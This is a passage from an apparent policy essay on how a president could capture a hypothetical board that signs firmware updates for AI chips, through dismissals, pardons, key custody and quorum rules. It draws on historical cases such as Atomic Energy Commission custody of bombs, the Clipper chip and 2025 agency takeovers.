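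One protection would be to publicize the board's public key widely and have each chip report which keys it trusts, so that buyers could detect a change. Congress could also make it a crime to sell a covered chip that trusts any other key, which would give a manufacturer a good reason to refuse to change the key and a way to justify that refusal to its shareholders.

### Pardons and immunity

The routes described so far rely on powers that a president has or can plausibly claim. A president who is willing to break the law might instead have someone copy the signing key, or send armed officers to take it. Criminal law deters such acts less than it once did.

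In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the case would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch. Unofficial acts have no immunity.

A president who asked the Justice Department to investigate a board member would have absolute immunity, even if the investigation was a sham. It is less clear whether he would be immune for ordering the board to cripple a rival. If Congress had validly put update authority beyond the president's control, a prosecutor could argue that he was using a power he did not have. But courts cannot examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, so proof that he wanted to hurt an opponent would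 not settle whether the order was official.

Only the president has immunity, but he can pardon the people who help him. A president can pardon any federal crime once someone has committed it, even before charges, and neither Congress nor a court can cancel the pardon. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol four years earlier. An official thinking of stealing a key for the president would know about that and might expect a pardon too.

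A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes or protect anyone from a civil suit. It does cover local crimes in Washington, DC, where the president has the pardon power that a governor would have in a state. That is a reason to keep the signing machine in a state rather than in DC, although federal officers can sometimes escape state prosecution for acts that federal law authorised.

Neither immunity nor a pardon makes an order lawful. A signer may still refuse it, and a judge may still forbid officials from carrying it out, as Boasberg did with the subpoenas.

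### Law, politics and obedience to courts

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Adrian Vermeule and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argue that the separation of powers designed in the 1780s no longer restrains presidents. Congress lacks information and acts slowly, so it gives the executive broad, vaguely worded powers. Judges hear about a crisis late and are reluctant to overrule officials who know more. After Watergate, Congress passed statutes to control war, emergencies and spending, and presidents worked around most of them.

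Posner and Vermeule think that politics, rather than law, restrains presidents, so they do not conclude that the United States is close to dictatorship. A president needs public support, must face elections, and cannot get much done if people distrust his motives. He may therefore tie his own hands, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting independent experts decide. On this view, the example board would be useful mainly as a signal that the president's motives can be trusted, and it would last as long as breaking it was unpopular.

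Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) is the classic counterexample. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills at once. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had declined to permit such seizures. A president who seized the signing key would be in the same position.

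Posner and Vermeule could reply that Truman was unpopular and that defying the Court would have ruined him. That pressure may explain why he complied, but his opponents also needed to agree on what he had to do, and the law defined that. People argue endlessly about whether a president has gone too far, and a judgment gives them a clear test of whether he has obeyed.

The recent record partly supports this. Lisa Cook kept her seat on the Fed board, and the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court, for now, blocks Trump from firing Fed board member* mentions two earlier Supreme Court rulings against Trump. In December 2025 the Court blocked his deployment of National Guard troops in Chicago, and about a week later he announced their withdrawal. In February 2026 it rejected most of his tariffs. He ended the emergency tariffs the same day but announced new ones under another statute.

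In the tariff case, the government did not have to stop collecting until the Supreme Court decided, about a year after the first of the tariffs. Lower courts had paused their own rulings until then (Congressional Research Service 2026). Truman's seizure lasted only 55 days, less than one of the board's update cycles.

Courts have had less success with acts that officials can finish within hours. In March 2025 Judge Boasberg ordered the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but the planes did not turn back. Signing an update takes even less time than a flight, so a president could use the key and contest the court's order afterward.

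Elections are also a doubtful safeguard against this abuse. A president who gained control of the key could use it to weaken the companies and critics that help an opposition compete, and voters could not punish this if it stayed secret.

### Speed and visibility

The table ranks the lawful or arguably lawful routes from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates based on the cases in this section.

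| Route | Time needed | Who would notice | What the president gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a clearance | A day | The member, perhaps nobody else | A member who cannot see the evidence |
| Have the chair delay a renewal | Days | The board and the company | One lapsed licence |
| Threaten a supplier in private | Days | Nobody, if the supplier gives in | Whatever the supplier can provide |
| Issue a defence-production order | Days to weeks | The supplier and probably the press | Computing or chips outside the board's control |
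| Open a criminal investigation | Weeks to months | The target, who may keep quiet | Frightened members or a resignation |
| Withhold money | Weeks to months | The board, then Congress | A board that cannot do its work |
| Review the rules | Up to 90 days or longer | Anyone who follows the review office's public list | A delayed or altered ruleset |
| Pass a new law | Months | Everyone | The whole of update authority |
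| Change the key in new chips | Months to years | Buyers who check | Control of a growing share of chips |

The fastest routes are mostly also the most secret, which is bad for the board. The slowest give opponents time to organise, while the first three could hurt a company before a court or a newspaper heard about them. A president would have most reason to begin with the chair, who can delay a licence renewal without making a threat or leaving much evidence of a motive. Congress could easily close that route by providing that a licence renews automatically unless three members vote, in public and with reasons, to refuse it. Private threats to suppliers are much harder to stop by statute, since the supplier may prefer to accept the bargain.

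## Physical custody of signing keys

Even if the example board voted unanimously for a new ruleset, no chip would change until someone signed the update with the key. Because a chip accepts any correctly signed update, a president who cannot win the board's votes may try to take the key instead.

A custodian who physically holds a signing key can refuse to use it, even if no statute grants that power. If the custodian refuses an unlawful order, whoever gave the order must find another custodian or seize the key. But a custodian can block a lawful order in the same way, so Congress would not want to make refusal too easy.

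The United States has before separated authority over atomic bombs and the keys to encrypted telephones from custody of them. In 2025, officials at two institutions refused to give the president's representatives access to a building and a payment system.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave custody of the country's atomic bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was much like the example board. It had five members, who served staggered five-year terms after a transitional period, and three made a quorum. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission took over on 1 January 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*.

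The commission had custody of the bombs, but the act also let the president direct it "to deliver such quantities of fissionable materials or weapons to the armed forces" as he thought national defence required. The act did not cover the use of the weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The delivery clause is still in the U.S. Code, slightly reworded, at *42 USC 2121*.

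The armed forces soon asked for the bombs. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute. Officers argued that they could not rely on weapons they had never handled. The director of the Los Alamos laboratory replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In June 1948 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, refused to support a transfer.

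Later that month the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Harry Truman sent bombers to Europe without atomic bombs. On 21 July the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called custody of the weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities". The commission kept the bombs because the president agreed with it. Lilienthal himself had said that any change in custody would need the president's authorisation.

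Even then, the commission depended on the military to look after the weapons. By 1950 it had 11 employees at one permanent storage site, alongside about 500 military personnel, including some 200 guards. If the president had ordered the guards to take the bombs, the commission's civilian employees could hardly have stopped them.

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), traces the loss of civilian custody to many small decisions. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military have non-nuclear bomb parts. In April 1951 he released a few nuclear components, a decision he had already made when he called in Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor. A commission paper sent to the Kennedy White House with the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* quotes Dean's view that this ended the commission's "civilian responsibility over a portion of our war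 reserve".

| Date | What the president transferred | What the commission still held |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bomb parts without nuclear material | All the nuclear components |
| April 1951 | A few nuclear components, sent to Guam | All but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs in early 1953 |
| June 1953 | Nuclear components to match parts already deployed | About half, if the president had granted all the military's requests up to October 1954 |
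| February 1959 | All weapons stationed with military units | About 18% |
| 1960–1961 | Further yearly allotments | Less than 10% |
| 1965–1966 | Further yearly allotments | About 6% |
| February 1967 | All remaining finished weapons | None |

For some of this period the commission's custody was only nominal. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower let the military station its most powerful bombs at bases and on ships but kept them in the commission's custody. Civilian custodians were impractical aboard warships, so from 1956 the commission appointed the ships' commanding officers as its custodians, though the same officers might be ordered to use the bombs.

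Under another 1956 agreement, if one of several military commanders declared a defence emergency, the commission's custodians had to release every finished weapon, even without specific approval from the president. In 1960 a new agreement reserved that decision for the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them.

In 1966 the commission itself, through its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the last weapons in its custody because doing so would save 36 positions and $293,000 a year.

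Removal protection did not matter in any of these transfers, because the delivery clause let the president get everything he wanted without dismissing a commissioner. Truman and Eisenhower were preparing for a Soviet attack, not trying to hurt domestic rivals, so this was not executive capture. But a president with worse motives could have used the clause just as easily. A chip statute would give the president the signing key if it let him direct the key's delivery "in the interest of national defense," even if it also protected the board's members from removal.

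Leaving out such a clause would not remove the pressure for one. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which civilians could store separately. Later designs sealed the core inside, and the time available for a decision fell from hours to minutes. Wellerstein argues that the bombs could have been designed to keep civilian custody workable if that had been the main concern. Similarly, if chip updates had to go out every ten minutes in an emergency, as Dalrymple proposed, a separate custodian would have no time to consider an order, and the military would have a serious argument for bypassing the custodian.

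### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy split into two 80-bit parts. Comparing the parts bit by bit produced the key, with a 0 wherever they matched and a 1 wherever they differed. Splitting the key this way, rather than cutting it in half, meant that someone with only one part knew nothing about it.

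The two "escrow agents" that kept the parts were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury (Froomkin 1996, *It Came From Planet Clipper*). This arrangement gave good protection against a thief or a corrupt employee at either agency, but none against a president, who could give both departments the same instruction.

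Froomkin, a law professor, also objected that no specific statute backed the safeguards. The administration had issued the rules for releasing keys as internal procedures, so it could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. Critics wanted a key holder outside the executive branch, such as a court or a private organisation. In testimony that May, Walker (1994), a computer security executive, argued that only Congress could balance privacy against national security, and that the executive branch should no longer decide this alone.

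The government partly gave way. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee in June that officials were considering escrow agents "outside the Cabinet Departments". That could have meant an independent agency, which critics might not have accepted because the president also appoints its members. In July, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that later systems could use private escrow agents.

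Clipper never got an outside key holder. Its use was voluntary and the public would not buy it, so the government never had to show that its escrow agents would resist improper pressure.

If Congress required all advanced AI chips to accept the board's updates, an owner who distrusted the custodian could not buy a different product. The quality of custody would then matter much more than it did for Clipper.

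Splitting a key is still a good idea if the holders have no common superior. The board could keep one part of its signing key and a federal court the other, so that a president would have to obtain both to sign an update. The court would need a narrow legal role, such as checking that the board had held a valid vote, because judges may not make chip policy. However, either holder could block an urgent security fix.

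### The Institute of Peace

Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit corporation that works to prevent and end wars. The president appoints most of its board and may by law remove an appointed member for serious reasons such as a felony conviction, malfeasance or persistent neglect of duty, or on the recommendation of eight board members or certain congressional committees.

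On 14 March 2025 the White House dismissed most of the board by email without following any of these procedures. The three remaining members were the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the president of the National Defense University, who sit on the board because of their other jobs. They named a new head of the institute to replace George Moose, a retired ambassador.

Moose and his staff refused to accept this. That day they turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Trump had created and Elon Musk publicly led. The team came back in the evening with two FBI agents, and the institute's lawyer persuaded them to leave.

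The refusal lasted about three days, until Monday, when the institute lost control of the building because of people it had counted on for protection. It had cancelled its contract with a private security company over the weekend, but one of the company's employees still had a key and let the team in. According to the institute's lawsuit, DOGE had threatened the company's other government contracts. Moose's staff called the Washington police, who made Moose leave instead of the intruders.

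The institute and several board members sued the next day. Judge Beryl Howell refused to issue an emergency order on 19 March. By the end of the month, the new leaders had dismissed nearly all the staff and arranged to transfer the headquarters to another government agency.

On 19 May Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful and declared the dismissals and the transfer of the building void. Moose's team got back into the building two days later and was in charge for about five weeks. On 27 June an appeals panel suspended her ruling, and the administration took control again. In December the State Department put Trump's name on the building.

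### The Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury sends out most federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. Other agencies decide whom to pay and certify that each payment is legal, and the Treasury then transfers the money. A key custodian similarly carries out decisions made by others.

In January 2025 DOGE representatives asked for access to the Treasury's payment systems, reportedly to stop some foreign aid. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, refused. He reportedly said that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop payments that another agency had properly certified.

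Lebryk was briefly acting Secretary after the inauguration on 20 January, until Scott Bessent took office on 28 January. By 31 January, Lebryk had been put on leave and had announced his retirement, and Bessent had approved the team's access. The refusal lasted for at most the first eleven days of the new administration. The team gained access without physical force because Lebryk had a superior who could lawfully replace him.

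The Treasury said the newcomers could only read the data. It later told a court that it had mistakenly given one of them, Marko Elez, the ability to change a payment database for about a day, but had found no sign that he used it.

Nineteen states sued on the evening of 7 February. Within hours Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily barred political appointees and DOGE staff from the systems. He also ordered anyone who had received access improperly to destroy all copies of the data they had downloaded. Another judge, Jeannette Vargas, extended the main restrictions on 21 February. She relaxed them in April and May, after the Treasury had trained and vetted several members of the team. The courts limited access quickly, but only after the team had had it for a week.

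### What a court can undo

A judge can return a building or declare a dismissal void, as Howell did. A signing key is harder to return, as Engelmayer's order to destroy copies shows, because a judge has no reliable way to check an official's sworn statement that no copy remains. In 1960 the Pentagon's rule for American nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces was that nobody could get one without authorisation except by "an act of force". The theft of a key would be harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because someone with improper access could copy the key and leave the original where it was.

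What a court could repair would depend on how the president had used the key:

- If he had tightened the rules against a rival, a judge could order the board to sign a newer update that restored the old rules. The rival would get its machines back but not the lost time.
- If he had loosened the rules for a friend, the friend might already have trained a model that the lawful rules prohibited. A judge could order its deletion, with the same difficulty of finding every copy.
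- If he had kept a copy of the key, no judgment could make the key safe again. The board would have to replace it.

Chip designers would have to plan for key replacement before selling any chips. NIST told the Senate in 1994 that nobody could give a Clipper chip a new key after investigators had used the old one, so an owner who wanted a new key had to buy new hardware. The same limitation in AI chips would mean replacing the processors in whole data centres. Even if the design allowed a new key, the update announcing it could not be signed with the old key alone, because anyone with a copy of the old key could sign an update announcing a different one. The board would need a separate recovery key, which the president would also want to control.

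A signed update, unlike a stolen secret, leaves a file that can serve as evidence. If the law required the board to publish every update, an owner could compare any new file with the public list. With Clipper, a person would not normally have noticed if the government had used the keys to decrypt their calls.

### What a few days would buy the example board

Suppose a White House team arrives at the example board with a new ruleset and demands a signature. The president has dismissed three members and has no replacements, so nobody can lawfully approve the update. The custodian refuses and locks the building. Similar refusals in the 2025 cases lasted between three and eleven days.

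This might be enough time to get a court order. Engelmayer acted within hours of receiving a complaint, but the Institute of Peace did not sue until the team was already inside. The board's lawyers should therefore prepare a complaint in advance and file it when the demand arrives. They could still lose, as the institute did at first. But their request would be simpler than the institute's, because the judge would only have to forbid the use of a key without three valid votes, not decide who should run an institution.

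A refusal also gives the board time to warn chip owners, which might help even more. An update takes effect only once the owner installs it, so a company that knew of a forced signature could reject the file and keep running under its existing permission, for up to three months if the previous update was new. A warning sent over one weekend could therefore protect a president's rivals for much longer than the custodian could keep control of the building.

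The warning would not stop the president's friends, who would willingly install a file that loosened their own rules. To prevent that, the custodian would have to keep the key from the team altogether.

A president can also choose to send the team in the last days before permissions expire. A three-day standoff that began at random would rarely coincide with that deadline, since three days are about 3% of a quarterly cycle. During those last days, a custodian who refuses to sign the president's ruleset also cannot sign a lawful one without the board's votes, so a rival's chips could stop working even though the key was safe. The board could reduce this risk by issuing each update several weeks before the old one expires.

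The guards and police around the key may matter as much as its custodian. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on military guards, and the institute relied on a company with other federal contracts and a police force that sided with the president's team. The board would do better to employ its own guards. Keeping the signing machine in a state, which is already advisable because of pardons, would also put it under police who do not answer to the federal government. Federal officers could still overpower the guards, but the president would have to use force openly instead of phoning a contractor.

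A custodian can hold out longer if colleagues also refuse. Lebryk's resistance ended once the new Secretary was willing to give access. If the board trained five custodians and any one could use the key, the president would need only one to agree. If signing required all five, a single refusal would stop him, but illness or a resignation could also stop a lawful update.

All of this assumes that the president lacks a majority on the board. Once three members have approved a partisan ruleset, a refusal to sign delays it only until the board finds someone who will.

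## Quorum rules, supermajority votes and what chips do when nobody signs

After Slaughter, a president can dismiss every member of the example board, but dismissing members doesn't give him the votes to issue an update, so Congress could constrain him by raising the number of votes an update needs. The president could then stop updates almost at will, but would need the Senate's help to issue one of his own. How well this protects his rivals depends on what the chips do when no update arrives.

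### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service describes several tools that Congress may still have:

- a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a body to act
- a supermajority vote, such as four of five
- Senate confirmation of the people who fill the posts
- procedural steps, such as public notice before a rule takes effect

These tools limit what an agency can do, but not whom a president may dismiss. The Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply to agencies generally. A four-vote rule would apply to only one board, so a president could argue that it lets two holdouts block the use of executive power. Congress could answer that the president is free to dismiss the holdouts, and that the Constitution itself makes him wait for the Senate to confirm their successors. That answer seems strong, but the Court has not considered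 it.

The effect of a quorum rule depends on whether it counts all seats or only the members in office. The FTC's own rules require only a majority of the commissioners in office, which is why it could keep working with two. If the example board's statute required four-fifths of the members in office, a president could dismiss four members and let one ally approve an update alone. To prevent this, the statute would have to require four members, however many seats are empty.

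A supermajority rule is meant to work with party balance. The president's party usually has a bare majority on a commission, so a higher threshold would require a vote from the other party. But party-balance statutes only cap the number of seats one party may hold. The law firm Cooley explains in *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* that Slaughter did not itself end the SEC's cap, and that the SEC could lawfully have three Republicans and no Democrats. According to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, these statutes also do not name either party. A president could therefore give the remaining seats to friendly independents.

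The caps are also untested in the Supreme Court. Daniel Hemel and Brian Feinstein counted 23 agencies with such caps in 2018. A president might argue that Congress may not narrow his choice of nominees, but a former FTC commissioner told The Washington Times (2025) that the administration had not challenged the caps as of March 2025. It had little need to, because a president can leave seats empty despite a cap.

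### Agencies that lost their quorum

Three agencies have recently gone long periods without enough members to decide cases. The last column of the table shows how many quarterly updates the example board would have missed in the same time.

| Agency | Members needed | Period without a quorum | Cases waiting | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | January 2017 to March 2022 | 3,793 | 20 |
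| National Labor Relations Board | 3 of 5 | Most of 2025 | About 500 | 3 |
| Federal Election Commission | 4 of 6 | From 1 May 2025, still without one on 7 December 2026 | More than 300 | 6 |

Trump's dismissal of one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with two members, one short of a quorum. Honigman's *The National Labor Relations Board Regains a Quorum and Resumes Operations* describes how the board could not decide cases, but an acting general counsel ran day-to-day enforcement. The backlog had reached 500 cases by the time of one nominee's Senate hearing, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Mountain of Work*. The Senate restored the quorum in December 2025 by approving a package of nominees 53–43, according to the same firm's *A Christmas Miracle*.

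The labour board had tried to prepare for such a gap late in 2007, when it expected to fall to two members. It delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom left within days. The other two decided nearly 600 cases over the next 27 months. In New Process Steel v. NLRB (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that two members could not use the board's powers. A properly constituted board can decide a labour case again, but if two members of a chip board had signed quarterly updates for 27 months, chips would already have enforced nine of them.

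The Merit Systems Protection Board had the longest gap, five years without a quorum. It began without any dismissal, because the Senate confirmed too few members. MeriTalk put the backlog at 3,793 cases. The board still had 226 of them to decide in October 2024, two and a half years after it regained a quorum, according to Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board has nearly eliminated the backlog* (2024).

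In 2025 the Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum again, after Trump dismissed Cathy Harris and another member retired. The administration was cutting the federal workforce at the time, and the board reported 11,166 appeals by 24 May, according to Government Executive (2025). Ascher argues in *Responding to a Quorumless Merit Systems Protection Board* that the lack of a quorum threatened to keep courts from reviewing the administration's personnel policies. Most employees must appeal to the board first, so its inactivity helped the president.

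A second member arrived that October, but the board still could not decide many cases. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that in about 40% of the appeals from the board's own judges' decisions, one of the two members stepped aside, which left the board without a quorum. If the example board needed four votes, two members could likewise stop an update by declaring a conflict of interest, without publicly voting against it.

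The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance rules, is the closest match to a supermajority board. At least four of its six members must agree on enforcement, advisory opinions and rules, according to the Congressional Research Service, and no party may hold more than three seats. A president's party therefore cannot use the commission against opponents without a vote from outside the party. This arrangement has also led to frequent deadlock, even with all six members present.

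The FEC was much easier to disable than to control. Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, and two Republicans resigned, which left the commission without a quorum by May 2025. A third Republican left later, and the two remaining members, both Democrats, could not act alone. Staff still reviewed campaign reports and accepted complaints, according to the FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, but nobody could resolve an enforcement case.

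Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that about a third of the waiting enforcement matters are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. One complaint from May 2025 concerns Trump's 2024 campaign committee, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. If the FEC runs out of time, the accused escapes a penalty. Depending on the chip's design, a chip board's failure to act in time might also let the accused escape, or it might cause a company that has done nothing wrong to lose its computing.

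### What a chip can do without a new signature

In the basic configuration Aarne and Petrie propose, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a smaller share, such as a majority, can extend the current one. That way, a single approver can't force concessions by threatening to let the rules expire. The example board could require four votes for new rules and three for an extension.

Easy extensions carry their own risk. Suppose that all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset, and one of them then secretly extends the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest three partial remedies:

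- Require more signatures for an extension, although this makes hostage-taking easier again.
- Have chips report which version they are running, although an owner could claim to have lost some of them.
- Keep each approver's private key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting updates.

A chip could also fall back to baseline rules when its permission expires. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computation that such rules might always allow. One is any work on a cluster of chips too small to be very dangerous, with an outside connection too slow for it to join a larger one. The other is a particular task that an authority has signed as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place.

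Petrie and colleagues compare baseline rules to a "bill of rights", because later updates could not take away the permissions they grant. This permanence is also their weakness, because nobody could withdraw approval from a model that proved dangerous, or reliably close a loophole. Aarne and Petrie think baseline rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

### Two missed updates under three designs

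Suppose the example board needs four votes to approve a new ruleset and its current rules expire on 1 April. In February the president dismisses two members and nominates no replacements. The three remaining members cannot approve the updates due on 1 April and 1 July.

| Design | From 1 April | From 1 July | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop | Every covered chip is idle | No change | Owners of exempt or older chips, and foreign competitors |
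| Chips keep the last rules | January's rules still apply | The same rules, now six months old | Anyone who prefers the existing rules |
| Chips fall back to baseline rules | Small clusters and approved models run, but large training runs stop | No change | Companies with approved models already in use |

**If the chips stop**, two dismissals shut down most of the country's advanced AI computing. This would hurt the president's friends as well as his rivals, so the shutdown is probably more useful to him as a threat than carried out. He could tell senators that the machines will restart when they confirm his nominees, and a hostile Senate could reply that he must first nominate acceptable people. The side that minds the shutdown less has the stronger position. That might be the president if his government's data centres are exempt while those in senators' states sit idle.

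**If the chips keep the last rules**, nobody's machines stop, and the president cannot impose a new restriction on a rival. He can only freeze the rules, which would still help him if the board had been about to restrict a friend's company.

Under this design, the statute would have to extend existing licences along with January's rules. Otherwise, if those rules require each company to renew its licence every quarter, every licensed company would have to stop when its licence expired, because nobody could issue a new one. Even with that extension, a company that had been unfairly refused a licence in January would remain shut out.

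Someone also has to sign the extension. In the example, the three remaining members could do so on 1 April and again on 1 July. But if the president dismissed a third member, the board could no longer extend anything. A court with a second key for extending licences could then sign instead, if its key could also extend the rules. Alternatively, chips could have rules that never expire, but then owners could ignore every later update.

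If the chips fall back to baseline rules, a company that runs approved models for its customers can continue, but one halfway through training its next model has to stop for six months. A newspaper or election campaign that rents computing to use existing models would hardly be affected. But an AI company that had fallen out of favour with the president could lose its place in the market, especially if its competitors had older, unrestricted chips.

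Keeping the last rules and licences is the best default if executive capture is the only concern, because the president then gains least from dismissing members. It is the worst of the three defaults for AI safety, because any known loophole stays open until four members agree. Baseline rules would be a reasonable compromise if engineers could build them well.

### When the president fills the seats

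A president can block an update by dismissing members, but he needs four votes to issue one. Suppose two of the three remaining members are his allies. If the Senate confirms two more, he has the four votes. Under a simple majority rule, he would have needed only one new member. He might need only one even under the supermajority rule, because the third remaining member knows he can dismiss her too and may vote with him to keep her job.

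The Senate can now confirm many nominees at once, and on 7 August 2026 it approved more than 70 in a single 51–47 vote. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that the package filled two seats on the labour board and gave Republicans enough votes to undo earlier decisions. By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn its own precedents. Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength* had raised the possibility that the board's two new Republicans might do so without waiting for a third. Congress should therefore put a chip board's voting threshold in the statute rather than leave it to custom.

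Package votes leave individual senators some power. Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump's Diplomatic Nominees* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as reporting that a single Republican can object to any nominee in a package. Several nominees for ambassador did not make it into one that week. But a senator has to notice a nominee to a technical board and care enough to oppose the president over the nomination.

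A change of Senate majority is a stronger check. Trump chose two Republicans for the FEC in February 2026, but a Senate committee did not advance them until 1 December, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). By then Democrats had won control of the next Senate. Former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). The full Senate was expected to vote on 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both. If it confirmed them, the FEC would have two members from each party, and all four would have to agree on any enforcement action.

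A Senate controlled by the opposition could keep a president from filling the chip board with allies for as long as its majority lasted, because he cannot appoint acting members to a commission. It could not restore a dismissed member, make him nominate anyone, or ensure that the people it confirmed would resist him later. A supermajority rule therefore protects the president's rivals best when the opposition controls the Senate and the chips keep running under their last signed rules. If the chips stop when nobody signs an update, the Senate prolongs the shutdown by refusing to confirm the president's nominees.

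### Thresholds and limits inside the chip

So far the four-vote rule has existed only in law. Congress could have it built into the chips by giving each member a separate key and requiring four signatures for an update. The two dismissed members' keys would still work after their dismissal, and their successors' keys would not work until four of the original keys had signed an update adding them.

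With three of the original members still in office, the new members would need the help of at least one person the president had dismissed. That would slow executive capture considerably. But it would also give former officials a veto over their lawful successors. A judge would probably order the former officials to hand over their keys.

Dalrymple wants the rules for approving updates to be changeable too, with "a quorum to change the quorum". This would let a national scheme become an international one without new hardware. But four cooperative members could use this power to lower the threshold to one signature, after which the president would need only one ally. The safer design would let later updates raise the threshold but never lower it. Firmware could check this rule fairly easily, because it only needs to compare two numbers.

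Limits on the content of later rules are harder to write, because firmware cannot easily detect whether a rule favours one company. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier. After a serious AI accident, for example, chips might start with a ban on all computations above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe.

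Under a ratchet, a president who controlled all five board seats could not shut down a rival whose work was already permitted, but he could still favour a friend by approving an exception that only the friend's method satisfied. A ratchet also gets weaker with time, because the board could not lower the original limit even if better algorithms made computations below it dangerous.

### Urgent safety updates

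A veto can block necessary updates as well as partisan ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that when all approvers must agree, the one most willing to accept risk effectively sets the limit for everyone. On a board that needs four of five votes, any two members could keep a dangerous training method legal. Empty seats can also block an update. If researchers discovered in April that owners could evade the limit on large training runs, the three remaining members of the example board could not fix the problem, even if they all agreed.

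Congress could reply by creating a separate, narrower path for urgent updates. For example, three members might be able to approve one if it met four conditions that the chip itself would check:

- It may only lower certain numerical limits, and only within a range fixed in advance.
- It applies to every chip and cannot introduce a licence.
- It lasts 14 days, after which the previous limits return automatically.
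- The board cannot issue another within 90 days without four votes.

Such an update could pause risky training while the Senate considered nominees or the members negotiated. It would be much less useful for fixing security flaws, because a fix usually needs new code, which could contain a hidden licence requirement. Outside experts could look for one if the board published the code before signing it, but doing so might also show attackers the flaw before owners installed the fix.

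A president with three allies could misuse even this narrow path. If a rival were about to finish training an important model, they could declare an emergency and lower the limit for two weeks. The same limit would apply to everyone it covered, but it would do the most damage to the company with the largest training run under way. Exempt government data centres could keep working. Congress could reduce this risk by letting training runs continue if they had already passed their safety tests, but an urgent update could not then stop a run whose dangers those tests had missed.
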